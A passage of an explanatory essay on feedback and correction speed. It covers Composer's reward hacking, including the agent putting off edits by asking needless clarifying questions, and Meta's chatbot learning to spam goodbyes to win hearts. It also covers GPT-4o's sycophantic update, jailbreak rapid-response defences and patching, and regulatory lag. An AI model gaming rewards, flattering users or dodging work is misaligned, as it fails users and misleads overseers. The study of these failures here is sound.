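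The other hack was harder to recognise because the behaviour is often desirable. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. A good agent asks when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward function Composer could always benefit from asking more. Monitoring showed that Composer was making edits less and less often, and the team changed the reward function until the rate stabilised.

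In both hacks, Composer exploited an option that carried no penalty but left the user's task undone. Tab also has a penalty-free option, since showing nothing earns zero, but its developers wanted the model to show nothing when its confidence was low.

A faster cycle would not have prevented either hack, because the rewards were wrong even for fresh data. Faster updates could have spread the hacks sooner, although they also let the team release a correction within hours. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a greater risk but also harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users trying to get work done complain, so each hack becomes a kind of bug report. The broken tool calls fit this argument poorly, because they presumably annoyed users, but the team's code was discarding those examples.

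*Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning after deployment, makes a broader case for this kind of training. It argues that developers give up performance indefinitely if they ignore the rewards their deployed agents receive and leave people to decide when to update. The argument is persuasive when the reward measures what the developers want, but much less so when users like a flaw, because they may not report it.

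### Heart reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's test of how much influence user approval should have. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart emoji to a reply, though only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in the weight on this prediction. In all three, separate reward models for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

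| Weight on predicted hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The trained models therefore learned to say goodbye more often. Both models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, repeating "bye" turn after turn. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition at a weight of 0.1, but more than half the total increase in goodbyes had already occurred at that weight.

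All three versions came from the same training process, so speed cannot explain the differences between them. The hack grew with the weight on predicted hearts, which set the gain here. The team chose its weights by trying several values and suggests that a better design would reward predicted hearts only when a reply is already very helpful.

Replies received more hearts, but the absolute gain was small, at most about 28 per 100,000 replies. For the middle version, the 95% confidence interval for the relative improvement runs from almost zero to about 19%.

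### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious problem with user approval when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that engineers built many candidate versions and tested a handful on some users. One version, called HH, did clearly better than the others: users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to flatter people and keep them talking, but OpenAI released it anyway because it had done well with users.

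The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Over the weekend, the company monitored early use while complaints spread on social media. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, describes ChatGPT enthusiastically encouraging a user who said they felt like both a god and a prophet.

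On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the recent updates "too sycophant-y and annoying", CTV News reported. Late that night, the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced the problem quickly because it required no retraining. The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow.

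OpenAI therefore made its first correction about three days after the rollout began, which is fast for a product that 500 million people used every week. But the rollback restored GG, a version from late March that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as sycophantic too. OpenAI did not want to lose that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Its milder flattery took months to correct, until a less flattering default model, GPT-5, arrived in August.

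### A quick signal and a missing test

The update was trained partly on a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

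A quick signal can change the outcome without dominating the reward. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs-ups have a weight of $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are

$$0.8 - 0.3w \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6 + 0.3w.$$

The flattering answer wins when $w$ exceeds one third. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It also mentioned changes to ChatGPT's memory and fresher data as possible contributors.

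The mismatch here was between quick ratings and much slower evidence of how flattery affects people's decisions. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o slowly, releasing five major updates in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. That interval is more than three hundred times as long as Composer's. Quick reactions can therefore mislead a company even if it rarely updates its model.

The other cause was that OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks. Running the existing automated tests faster or for longer would not have filled this gap in measurement, because they covered other qualities. Some expert testers had warned before the release that the model felt slightly off, early enough for the company to act, but it had no sycophancy score to weigh against the positive figures from users. Such a test was possible at the time, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries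 note.

A longer A/B test might have revealed the problem. Nolan quotes a guess by the journalist Kelsey Piper that flattering answers win side-by-side comparisons but users come to hate flattery when it is everywhere. If Piper is right, the length of the test matters, and speed was part of the second cause too. But HH also did well on daily return, which takes longer to measure than a preference between two answers. Among users who enjoyed the flattery, a longer test could have made HH look even better.

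The release decision can also act as training. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, a post on the forum mirror GreaterWrong, compares it to a slow step of reinforcement learning, in which a company keeps a change only if it improves user retention. Testing a handful of candidates every ten weeks is weak selection compared with thousands of training steps, but it means that removing thumbs-ups from the reward would not have removed all the pressure towards flattery.

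OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let concerns about behaviour block a release, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently.

### Approval now and regret later

Evidence from another company suggests that the conflict between quick approval and later judgment is not unique to GPT-4o. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for any that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions to the model. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

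In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users also regretted what they had done on Claude's advice. A few who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them later said that the words were not really theirs. The study doesn't show how often people regret conversations they had approved of, because the regrets are individual examples and only some users leave ratings. But it shows that user approval is a poor way to detect this kind of harm. Even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the riskier response.

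The obvious remedy is to train on slower signals, but Han and colleagues found that very long-term ones, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to predict from individual replies. These signals are also out of date by the time they arrive. If a company released a checkpoint every five hours, a user's judgment after three months would be about a model 432 checkpoints old.

Slow signals are more practical for deciding which fast ones to trust. Han and colleagues chose hearts this way. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day heart ratio went with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. But this correlation comes from models that had not been trained to collect hearts, and it could weaken once training rewards hearts.

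Retention is also a doubtful measure of whether users are better off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study by OpenAI and MIT in which the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely people might use a chatbot more. A company that replaced thumbs-ups with daily visits would still have chosen HH, so a slower signal helps only if it measures something closer to the user's real interests.

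### When feedback comes at the end of a long task

As coding agents take on longer tasks, users react less often. Jackson and colleagues expect people to leave Composer working in the background and return every few hours or less often. They describe the resulting feedback as clearer, because the user judges a finished result instead of a single edit. This could correct some of the bias in quick reactions, since an edit that looks good may turn out not to work.

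Whether it is worthwhile to get fewer but clearer verdicts from users depends on how much clearer they are. If users give a quarter as many verdicts, the random error in the average doubles, so each verdict must have half the random error it had before to make up for the loss. Users also have to check the finished work properly. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, describes verification as increasingly the biggest bottleneck in software development with agents.

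Long tasks also make it harder to stay on-policy. If a task takes 20 hours and the company releases a checkpoint every five hours, the feedback arrives four checkpoints late. The company can train on older data, update less often, or discard the longest tasks, which are probably the ones where the agent most needs to improve. In the stochastic case of the regret theory, a delay of this size would add little regret, but the theory assumes the learner can match each piece of feedback to the choice it refers to.

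An overall judgment of a long task gives only a vague idea of what went wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, gives the example of an agent that tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, receives an error message and carries on. One such mistake among hundreds of tool calls hardly affects the final reward. Cursor adds a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. Then, for that turn only, it trains the model to give similar probabilities without the hint. This makes the correction more precise, but a person or program still has to find the mistake.

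Users' written comments can help locate a mistake, but they are hard to interpret. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a single reply may call for several changes that apply in different situations, or may not be a reliable basis for any lasting change. For example, if a user asks for shorter answers while fixing an urgent bug, the model shouldn't necessarily write shorter answers for everyone.

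Another option is to keep the model's weights fixed. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents that learn through a memory system and receive feedback only after a whole task. The simplest feedback is a single bit that records whether the final state of a database is correct, much like a customer confirming that a problem is solved. Because the weights never change, late feedback still applies to the same underlying model, although its memory may have changed in the meantime.

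## Finding and patching jailbreaks and software flaws

A *jailbreak* is a way of phrasing a request that gets a language model to give harmful help its developer trained it to refuse. Attackers can try new jailbreaks continually, while the model and the filters around it change only when the developer patches them. Ordinary software has the same problem, because a flawed program stays flawed until its maintainers release a fix and its users install it.

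The attackers are the learner here, like the spammers in the spam-filter game, and the overseer is whoever maintains the model or program. Since the learner is a whole population, it can adapt suddenly. One person may need weeks to find a flaw, but thousands of others can use it within hours of reading about it.

### The four parts of the exposure window

Once attackers have begun to use a flaw, the exposure window stays open until the developer has detected the flaw, built a fix, tested it and rolled it out. The share of time each step takes varies a lot. A company that runs its own model can change a filter for every user at once, so rollout may take minutes, but the maintainers of a program that runs on other people's computers have to wait for each owner to update.

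Suppose attackers succeed $\lambda$ times a day while the flaw is open, and a share $\rho$ of their attacks still works after the fix. If the window lasts $W$ days, the expected number of successes over $H$ days is

$$M = \lambda\big[W + \rho\,(H - W)\big], \qquad W = W_{\text{detect}} + W_{\text{build}} + W_{\text{test}} + W_{\text{rollout}}.$$

In a hypothetical 90-day period, 20 attacks succeed each day before a fix, which then stops 14 out of 15. Detection takes ten days, building the fix takes one, testing it takes two and rolling it out takes one.

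| Change | Window | Successes in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 days | 381 |
| A perfect fix | 14 days | 280 |
| Detection in three days instead of ten | 7 days | 251 |
| Both | 7 days | 140 |

Faster detection helps more than a perfect fix here. In general, shortening the window by $\delta$ days beats perfecting the fix when

$$\delta\,(1-\rho) > \rho\,(H-W),$$

which in this example means more than about 5.4 days. If the fix stopped only half of the attacks, the developer would have to save 76 days to match a perfect fix. That is impossible with a 14-day window, so the developer should improve the fix first.

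The weakest assumption is that the attack rate is constant. If attacks multiply once a flaw becomes public, a day saved after that point prevents far more attacks than a day saved before it.

### Blocking a jailbreak after one example

Attackers have publicly broken even state-of-the-art jailbreak defences within hours of release, as Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rapid Response*. Developers would prefer a model that nobody can jailbreak, but the researchers propose accepting that some attacks will succeed and blocking each new kind soon after it appears. Their founding study of this approach measures how much protection a developer gets from a handful of examples of each.

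The researchers used six published families of jailbreak against three language models. A separate model, the *input guard*, checked each request before the main model answered it. For each family, they collected examples for the defence to learn from, new attacks of the same kind, and altered variants to represent attackers who adapt to a patch.

All the defences relied on *jailbreak proliferation*, in which a language model imitates an observed attack with other harmful requests. The researchers made 1,000 attempts at imitation for each family and compared five ways to use the results:

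- fine-tune the input guard on the imitations, together with harmless requests;
- write text-matching rules that block them;
- train a simple classifier on numerical representations of requests;
- show the guard the five known attacks most similar to each new request;
- add a protective instruction to the end of the user's request.

Fine-tuning the guard worked best. After one example from each family, it cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold and of unseen variants more than 15-fold. Text-matching rules also cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants.

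When the researchers fine-tuned the guard on the observed examples alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over both test sets, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of imitations. A developer can therefore use computation to get some of the coverage that would otherwise require waiting for more attacks.

### What happens before the first example

Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if not in time to stop the answer. This is often reasonable, because users expect to see an answer as the model writes it, a thorough check of every answer may cost too much, and human reviewers are slow. In the experiments, another language model judged which attacks had succeeded, and the researchers treated its verdicts as correct.

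The benchmark therefore starts after detection. "Rapid" describes how few examples a defence needs, and the study does not measure how long a company would take to find them. In the worked example, detection took ten of the fourteen days.

Missed attacks also limit what a good patch can achieve. Suppose the developer detects the families behind 90% of successful attacks and cuts those 240-fold, while the remaining 10% go unnoticed. The share that still succeeds is

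$$0.1 + \frac{0.9}{240} \approx 0.104,$$

so the overall cut is less than tenfold. Detecting 99% would raise it to about 71-fold. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private and uses it sparingly is presumably harder to detect than one who posts it on a forum, so the missed attacks may include the most dangerous ones.

Peng and colleagues suggest rewarding outsiders who report jailbreaks. This works best if most people who discover jailbreaks are benevolent and use methods similar to those of malicious users. They also limit their proposal to cases where each failure does little harm. If a single answer could cause a disaster, a patch after the first success comes too late, and the developer might do better to withhold the model until its filters improve. Rapid response is more promising when an attacker needs a long series of answers, or when people tend to try a jailbreak on something trivial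 before using it for anything dangerous.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Finding flaws faster shortens the time they can be exploited only if someone has time to build the fixes. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives its partners access to an AI model, Mythos, to find flaws in critical software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and records them in a public ledger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for the security firm VulnCheck, analyses the September version of the ledger, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) covers the November version. The November figure for reports to maintainers comes from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

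| | Early September | Early November |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |

In about two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes to the ledger, bringing the totals to 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. Most of the findings had not reached a maintainer, so it is fairer to compare the fixes with the 4,866 reports that maintainers had received. The ledger marks about 4% of those as fixed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human validation as the bottleneck. By October, the company's staff had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates.

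Finding flaws faster can lengthen the wait for a fix. If a hypothetical project receives 20 valid reports a week and its volunteers can fix five, it has 150 unfixed flaws after ten weeks. If the volunteers take them in order, the newest one will wait 30 weeks. If reports arrive twice as fast and the volunteers keep fixing five a week, the backlog after ten weeks is 350 and the wait is 70 weeks. The volunteers can reduce the harm by fixing the most dangerous flaws first, but someone then has to sort the reports.

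Invalid reports also take up maintainers' time. Anthropic's new scanning service is free and voluntary, but VulnCheck argues that it shifts the work of validating reports to maintainers. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. VulnCheck also questions how Anthropic treats duplicates and withdrawn findings when it claims that 94.2% of its findings are real.

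The ledger probably understates the number of fixes. It lists fifteen in two months, or fewer than two a week, and at that pace maintainers would need about fifty years to clear the reports they already have. Slow record-keeping may explain part of the low count. Cornelißen (2026) also points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only the open-source part of the project. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may find and patch flaws in their own products, and those fixes would not appear in it. The ledger is therefore better evidence that open-source software has a backlog than that the whole project is failing.

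The danger of the backlog depends on whether attackers find the same flaws. VulnCheck identified only two cases of exploitation among 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. That is reassuring about those 442, but it is weak evidence about flaws that are still secret and unfixed. As AI models get better at finding flaws, it also becomes less safe to assume that only defenders know about a given flaw.

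### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Two flaws in the programming language PHP, together called PHP2Shell, set off a race between attackers and defenders. The flaws could let an outsider take over a server without logging in. They affected every version of PHP released in the previous decade, and about 70% of websites whose server-side language is known use PHP. Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, reports that the security firms Calif and Wiz found the flaws in August with help from an OpenAI project. The PHP Foundation planned to announce the flaws and release the patches together on 21 October.

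The times below are in GMT. Most come from Poireault, but those from 10:13 to 14:00 come from CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026). CrowdSec sells protection against such attacks.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Researchers find the flaws |
| 17 October | Someone tries an exploit on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October | A forum user leaks information about the flaws |
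| 21 October, about 02:00 | More exploits start to reach Amazon's decoys |
| 21 October, 10:13 | CrowdSec starts blocking suspicious requests |
| 21 October, 13:34 | The official records of the flaws appear |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP Foundation releases its fix |

Defenders had known about the flaws for seven to twelve weeks when the fix came out. The delay gave them time to build and test the fix, and probably did little harm while nobody else knew. The attempt on 17 October suggests that someone else knew, although Amazon's researchers could not tell how that person had learned of the flaws.

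After the leak, some organisations shortened their exposure without an official patch. French public administrations and the University of Vienna took websites offline. CrowdSec had a *virtual patch* running 3 hours and 47 minutes before the official fix. A virtual patch is a rule that blocks suspicious requests before they reach the flawed program. It works much like an input guard in front of a language model, and developers can deploy either one without changing the program or model behind it.

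Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, reported thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it. Even on a cautious reading, the hourly rate rose at least fiftyfold. A published patch protects those who install it but also draws attention to everyone who hasn't. More exploits appeared within hours of the release.

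Many servers remained vulnerable after 21 October. The PHP Foundation fixed only version 8.2 and later, and Arghire (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers run outdated versions. Their owners had to move to a newer version, which can mean rewriting parts of a website. Suppose that half of all owners install a fix after one day, 40% after ten days and the remaining 10% not within 90 days. The average server is then exposed for 13.5 of the first 90 days after the release, and the last group accounts for nine of those 13.5 days. Releasing the patch a day sooner would matter less than persuading a few owners in the last group to update.

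### Whether the response was an overreaction

In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The attacks did less damage than many had feared. By 26 October, one research laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, whose configuration favoured the attackers. The security firm Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

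Three days later, one security company had seen at least six successful exploitations, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). Another company alleged that a Chinese group had combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw to break into servers affiliated with the US government.

Rapid patching may have prevented many breaches, but it can't fully explain why there were so few. Servers running old PHP versions had no official patch, so attackers with a reliable exploit should have been able to break into many of them. The better explanation is that the public exploits did not work reliably on ordinary servers, as CrowdSec reported at the time. It was still sensible for defenders to hurry, because on 21 October nobody could count on exploits being unreliable. The security firm Trail of Bits had a working exploit that it kept private and that its chief executive called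 "production-grade", so a skilled attacker could presumably have built one too.

### What a hasty patch can break

If a patch makes a model's filter stricter, the model may refuse harmless requests. Even a small increase in these refusals affects many people, because harmless requests vastly outnumber jailbreaks. Suppose a model receives ten million requests a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. If a patch wrongly blocks an extra 0.1% of the harmless requests, that is about 10,000 a day, or ten for every jailbreak it could stop. If the developer adds twenty such patches in a year and each blocks different requests, the model will refuse an extra 2% of harmless requests.

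Peng and colleagues measured how often the defences refused requests from WildChat, a collection of real requests to ChatGPT. All five defences raised the refusal rate by a margin the researchers considered acceptable, and fine-tuning the guard raised it least. But they had set the fine-tuned guard's threshold to keep the refusal rate at its original level, and had trained the guard on other harmless requests from WildChat. They acknowledge that it may have done well partly because it had adapted to that collection. WildChat had also been filtered to remove inappropriate content, so it probably contains few requests that merely sound dangerous, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose. A patch is most likely to block requests of this kind by mistake.

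Detecting a small increase in refusals takes a large test. If a model refuses 1% of harmless requests and its new version refuses 1.1%, a developer who tests each version on a separate sample needs about 160,000 requests per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A program can run such a test quickly if the requests already exist. Collecting harmless requests that resemble the new jailbreak takes longer, and a developer in a hurry may leave them out.

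Another danger is that a fix covers only the reported example, as the text-matching rules in Peng and colleagues' study did. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found the same problem in software in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. From May 2026, they had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious and complex flaws. They varied the instructions, the information the models received, and whether the models could check and revise their work. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved.

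Both models had a low success rate. Some patches closed only a few of the vulnerable paths, and others passed the tests without removing the underlying cause. Some also caused *regressions*, subtle changes that broke something else in the program. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that a highly automated process is currently more likely to fail in one of these ways than to fix the flaw. The sample consisted of only six difficult flaws. Developers have since released stronger models, so the success rate may already be out of date. The failures are still a reason for caution about clearing a backlog automatically. If a project marks a flaw as fixed after a partial patch, its maintainers stop working on it while attackers can still use the remaining paths.

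The choice between a quick patch and a thorough one depends on how soon the developer would notice that the patch had failed. Suppose each patch removes a fraction $q$ of the attacks that still work, and each round of detection and repair takes $W$ days. The total exposure, measured in days at the original attack rate, is

$$W + (1-q)W + (1-q)^2W + \dots = \frac{W}{q}.$$

Suppose a quick patch takes one day and removes half of the remaining attacks, while a careful one takes three days and removes 90%. If detection takes five days in each round, quick patches give a total exposure of $6/0.5 = 12$ days and careful ones $8/0.9 \approx 8.9$ days. If detection takes half a day, the totals are 3 and about 3.9 days, so quick patches do better. The totals are equal when detection takes a day and a half. Quick, partial patches therefore suit a company that monitors its own model closely and can replace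 a filter within hours. They are much less suitable for a software library, because its maintainers may not hear of a new attack for weeks and every further patch has to reach all of its users.

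## How often regulators update rules for AI and for car emissions

The maintainers of a chatbot can replace a filter within hours, but a regulator may need years to change a rule. In *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, Margan uses *pacing problem* for cases in which innovation far outpaces regulation and the lag becomes unreasonable. Some lag is useful, because regulators need time to learn what a technology does and whether it will last. In *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), Tekla Emborg cites the legal scholar Gary Marchant's 2011 description of the problem. Emborg notes that new products now spread quickly, since Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months. Regulators can respond by working faster or by slowing the technology, for example with a mandatory wait between models.

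The *Collingridge dilemma*, named after David Collingridge, explains why it is hard to choose when to introduce a rule. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive. An overseer therefore has to choose between noise and lag, because an early rule rests on little evidence and a late one corrects behaviour that has already spread.

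A regulatory cycle has six stages. Regulators notice a problem, draft a rule and adopt it. The rule then takes effect, an authority enforces it, and it may later be revised. The lag runs from when the problem first appears until the rule takes effect, or until enforcement begins if companies ignore the rule while it carries no penalty.

Drafting often takes months or years. In the procedure Margan describes, an agency writes a proposal, publishes it for comment, revises it and publishes the final rule. An agency can publish the final text of an uncontroversial rule at once, and the rule takes effect unless someone objects within a set number of days.

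### The EU AI Act from proposal to application

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The draft classified AI systems by their intended purpose and imposed strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as predicting whether a person will reoffend. Schrepel (2026) explains in *Adaptive Regulation* that ChatGPT did not fit this scheme when it appeared in November 2022. The same model could help with a medical diagnosis, write a poem or write software, so it had no single purpose to classify.

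The EU's two legislative bodies, the Parliament and the Council of member governments, therefore added a chapter on *general-purpose models*, which sets duties based on a model's capabilities. They could do this because the Act was still a draft. Most dates in the table come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| Stage | General-purpose models | High-risk uses listed in the Act |
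|---|---|---|
| Noticing | November 2022, with ChatGPT | Before April 2021 |
| Drafting | Added during the negotiations | Proposed in April 2021 |
| Adoption | June 2024 | June 2024 |
| Application | 2 August 2025 | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Enforcement | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Revision | Review of the whole Act every four years, first due in August 2029 | Review of the list every year |

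The rules for general-purpose models began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and enforcement began after 44 months. At GPT-4o's pace of one major update about every ten weeks, a company would make about 19 major updates in 44 months.

China's internet regulator reacted much faster than the EU. According to Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, it issued rules on synthetic content on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. New rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months later. Neuillé uses this to show how quickly rules become obsolete, but it also shows how quickly a regulator can update them. The Chinese agency could issue the new rules itself, while the EU needed its two legislative bodies to agree.

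As of early December 2026, the AI Act's bans on certain practices and its duties for general-purpose models apply, and enforcement of both has begun. The rules for the high-risk uses it lists will apply in a year. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply on 2 August 2028, more than seven years after the Act was proposed.

### Changing the compute threshold

The chapter on general-purpose models sets a threshold for training computation that is likely to become outdated quickly. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. The developer then has extra duties, including assessing and reducing those risks.

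Computation is a proxy for capability, and the relation between them changes. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. A model as capable as one that took $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP to train in 2024 would take only $0.5\times10^{25}$ in 2026, so the presumption would no longer cover it. More efficient hardware, by contrast, makes large training runs cheaper, so models well behind the frontier can cross the threshold.

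The Commission can change the threshold through a *delegated act*, which amends non-essential parts of a law without new legislation. The procedure appears in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. In the example, the computation needed for a given capability falls by about 29% in six months, so even the full six-month objection period makes the threshold only modestly more outdated. If the Commission took two years to notice the problem and draft a new threshold, that delay would have a much larger effect.

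Delegated acts are quick because they can change only certain details, so the Commission could not have used one to add the chapter on general-purpose models. A regulator with this power can update a number but has to wait for legislators when the whole approach stops working.

### Fast reporting and slow revision

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) compares the reporting deadlines in New York and California, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the audits in Illinois.

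| State law | In force | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Large developers undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |

These intervals measure how quickly the states receive information, not how quickly they can change their rules. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them. Suppose a legislature takes 400 days from the first report of a new kind of incident to bring an amended law into force. If developers report after 3 days instead of 15, the total falls from 415 days to 403, or by about 3%.

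Fast reports are more useful when officials can act under existing rules, for example by warning other developers. If a developer stops following its safety procedures at a random time, the next annual audit is six months away on average. But an auditor may find problems that the developer has not noticed or would rather not report, so a state with a 72-hour reporting deadline can still benefit from annual audits.

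### How carmakers adapted to a fixed test

European carmakers had many years to adapt to one unchanging test. Regulators measured a car's carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions in a laboratory by running the car through a set driving pattern on rollers. This test, the New European Driving Cycle, was last amended in the 1990s. In 2009 the EU set mandatory limits on carmakers' average emissions, with penalties for exceeding them. The carmakers were the learner, and the regulators who maintained the test and the limits were the overseer.

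In *From Laboratory to Road*, a report for the research organisation International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019) compared official emissions with real fuel use for about 1.3 million cars from eight countries. They found that the gap between real and official emissions grew from about 8% of the official value for cars from 2001 to 39% for cars from 2017. The table gives EU averages, with the road values estimated from the records of drivers who use the German website Spritmonitor.

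| Year | Official CO2 (g/km) | Estimated CO2 on the road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2008 | 154 | 178 | 16% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Official emissions fell by 30% between 2001 and 2017, but emissions on the road fell by only about 10%. The test was the same before and after 2009, yet the gap between official and road emissions grew by 9 percentage points in the seven years to 2008 and by 21 in the next seven. The test became a much worse guide once carmakers had to meet binding limits on its results. Reward models have the same weakness, since their errors matter most once a policy optimises against them.

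The limits probably still helped reduce emissions. Emissions on the road fell by 4 g/km between 2001 and 2008 and by 14 g/km between 2008 and 2015. Other causes, such as fuel prices, may have contributed, but carmakers do not appear to have met the limits only in official figures.

Tietge and colleagues attribute most of the gap's growth to carmakers who optimised their cars for the test and used loopholes in the procedure. For example, laboratories simulated air and rolling resistance using values that the carmakers supplied, and independent testers measured higher ones. Laboratories also switched off air conditioning, which uses fuel on the road. The gap tended to jump when a carmaker redesigned a model, so carmakers adapted slowly, but the test stayed the same long enough for them to adapt over several generations of cars.

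The scholarly review *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe* puts more emphasis on driving behaviour, traffic, wind, rain and hills. These factors help explain why a gap exists. They explain its growth less convincingly, because weather and hills hardly changed between 2001 and 2017, and earlier ICCT reports found that driver behaviour could not account for the increase.

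The gap stopped growing after 2015. Carmakers may have used up most of the available loopholes, as one would expect when a learner has almost finished adapting to a fixed overseer. But Tietge and colleagues also mention that carmakers had already met their 2015 target, may have launched fewer new models before the test changed, and were selling fewer diesel cars, which tend to have larger gaps. The data cannot show how much each factor contributed.

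### The new test and the fuel meters

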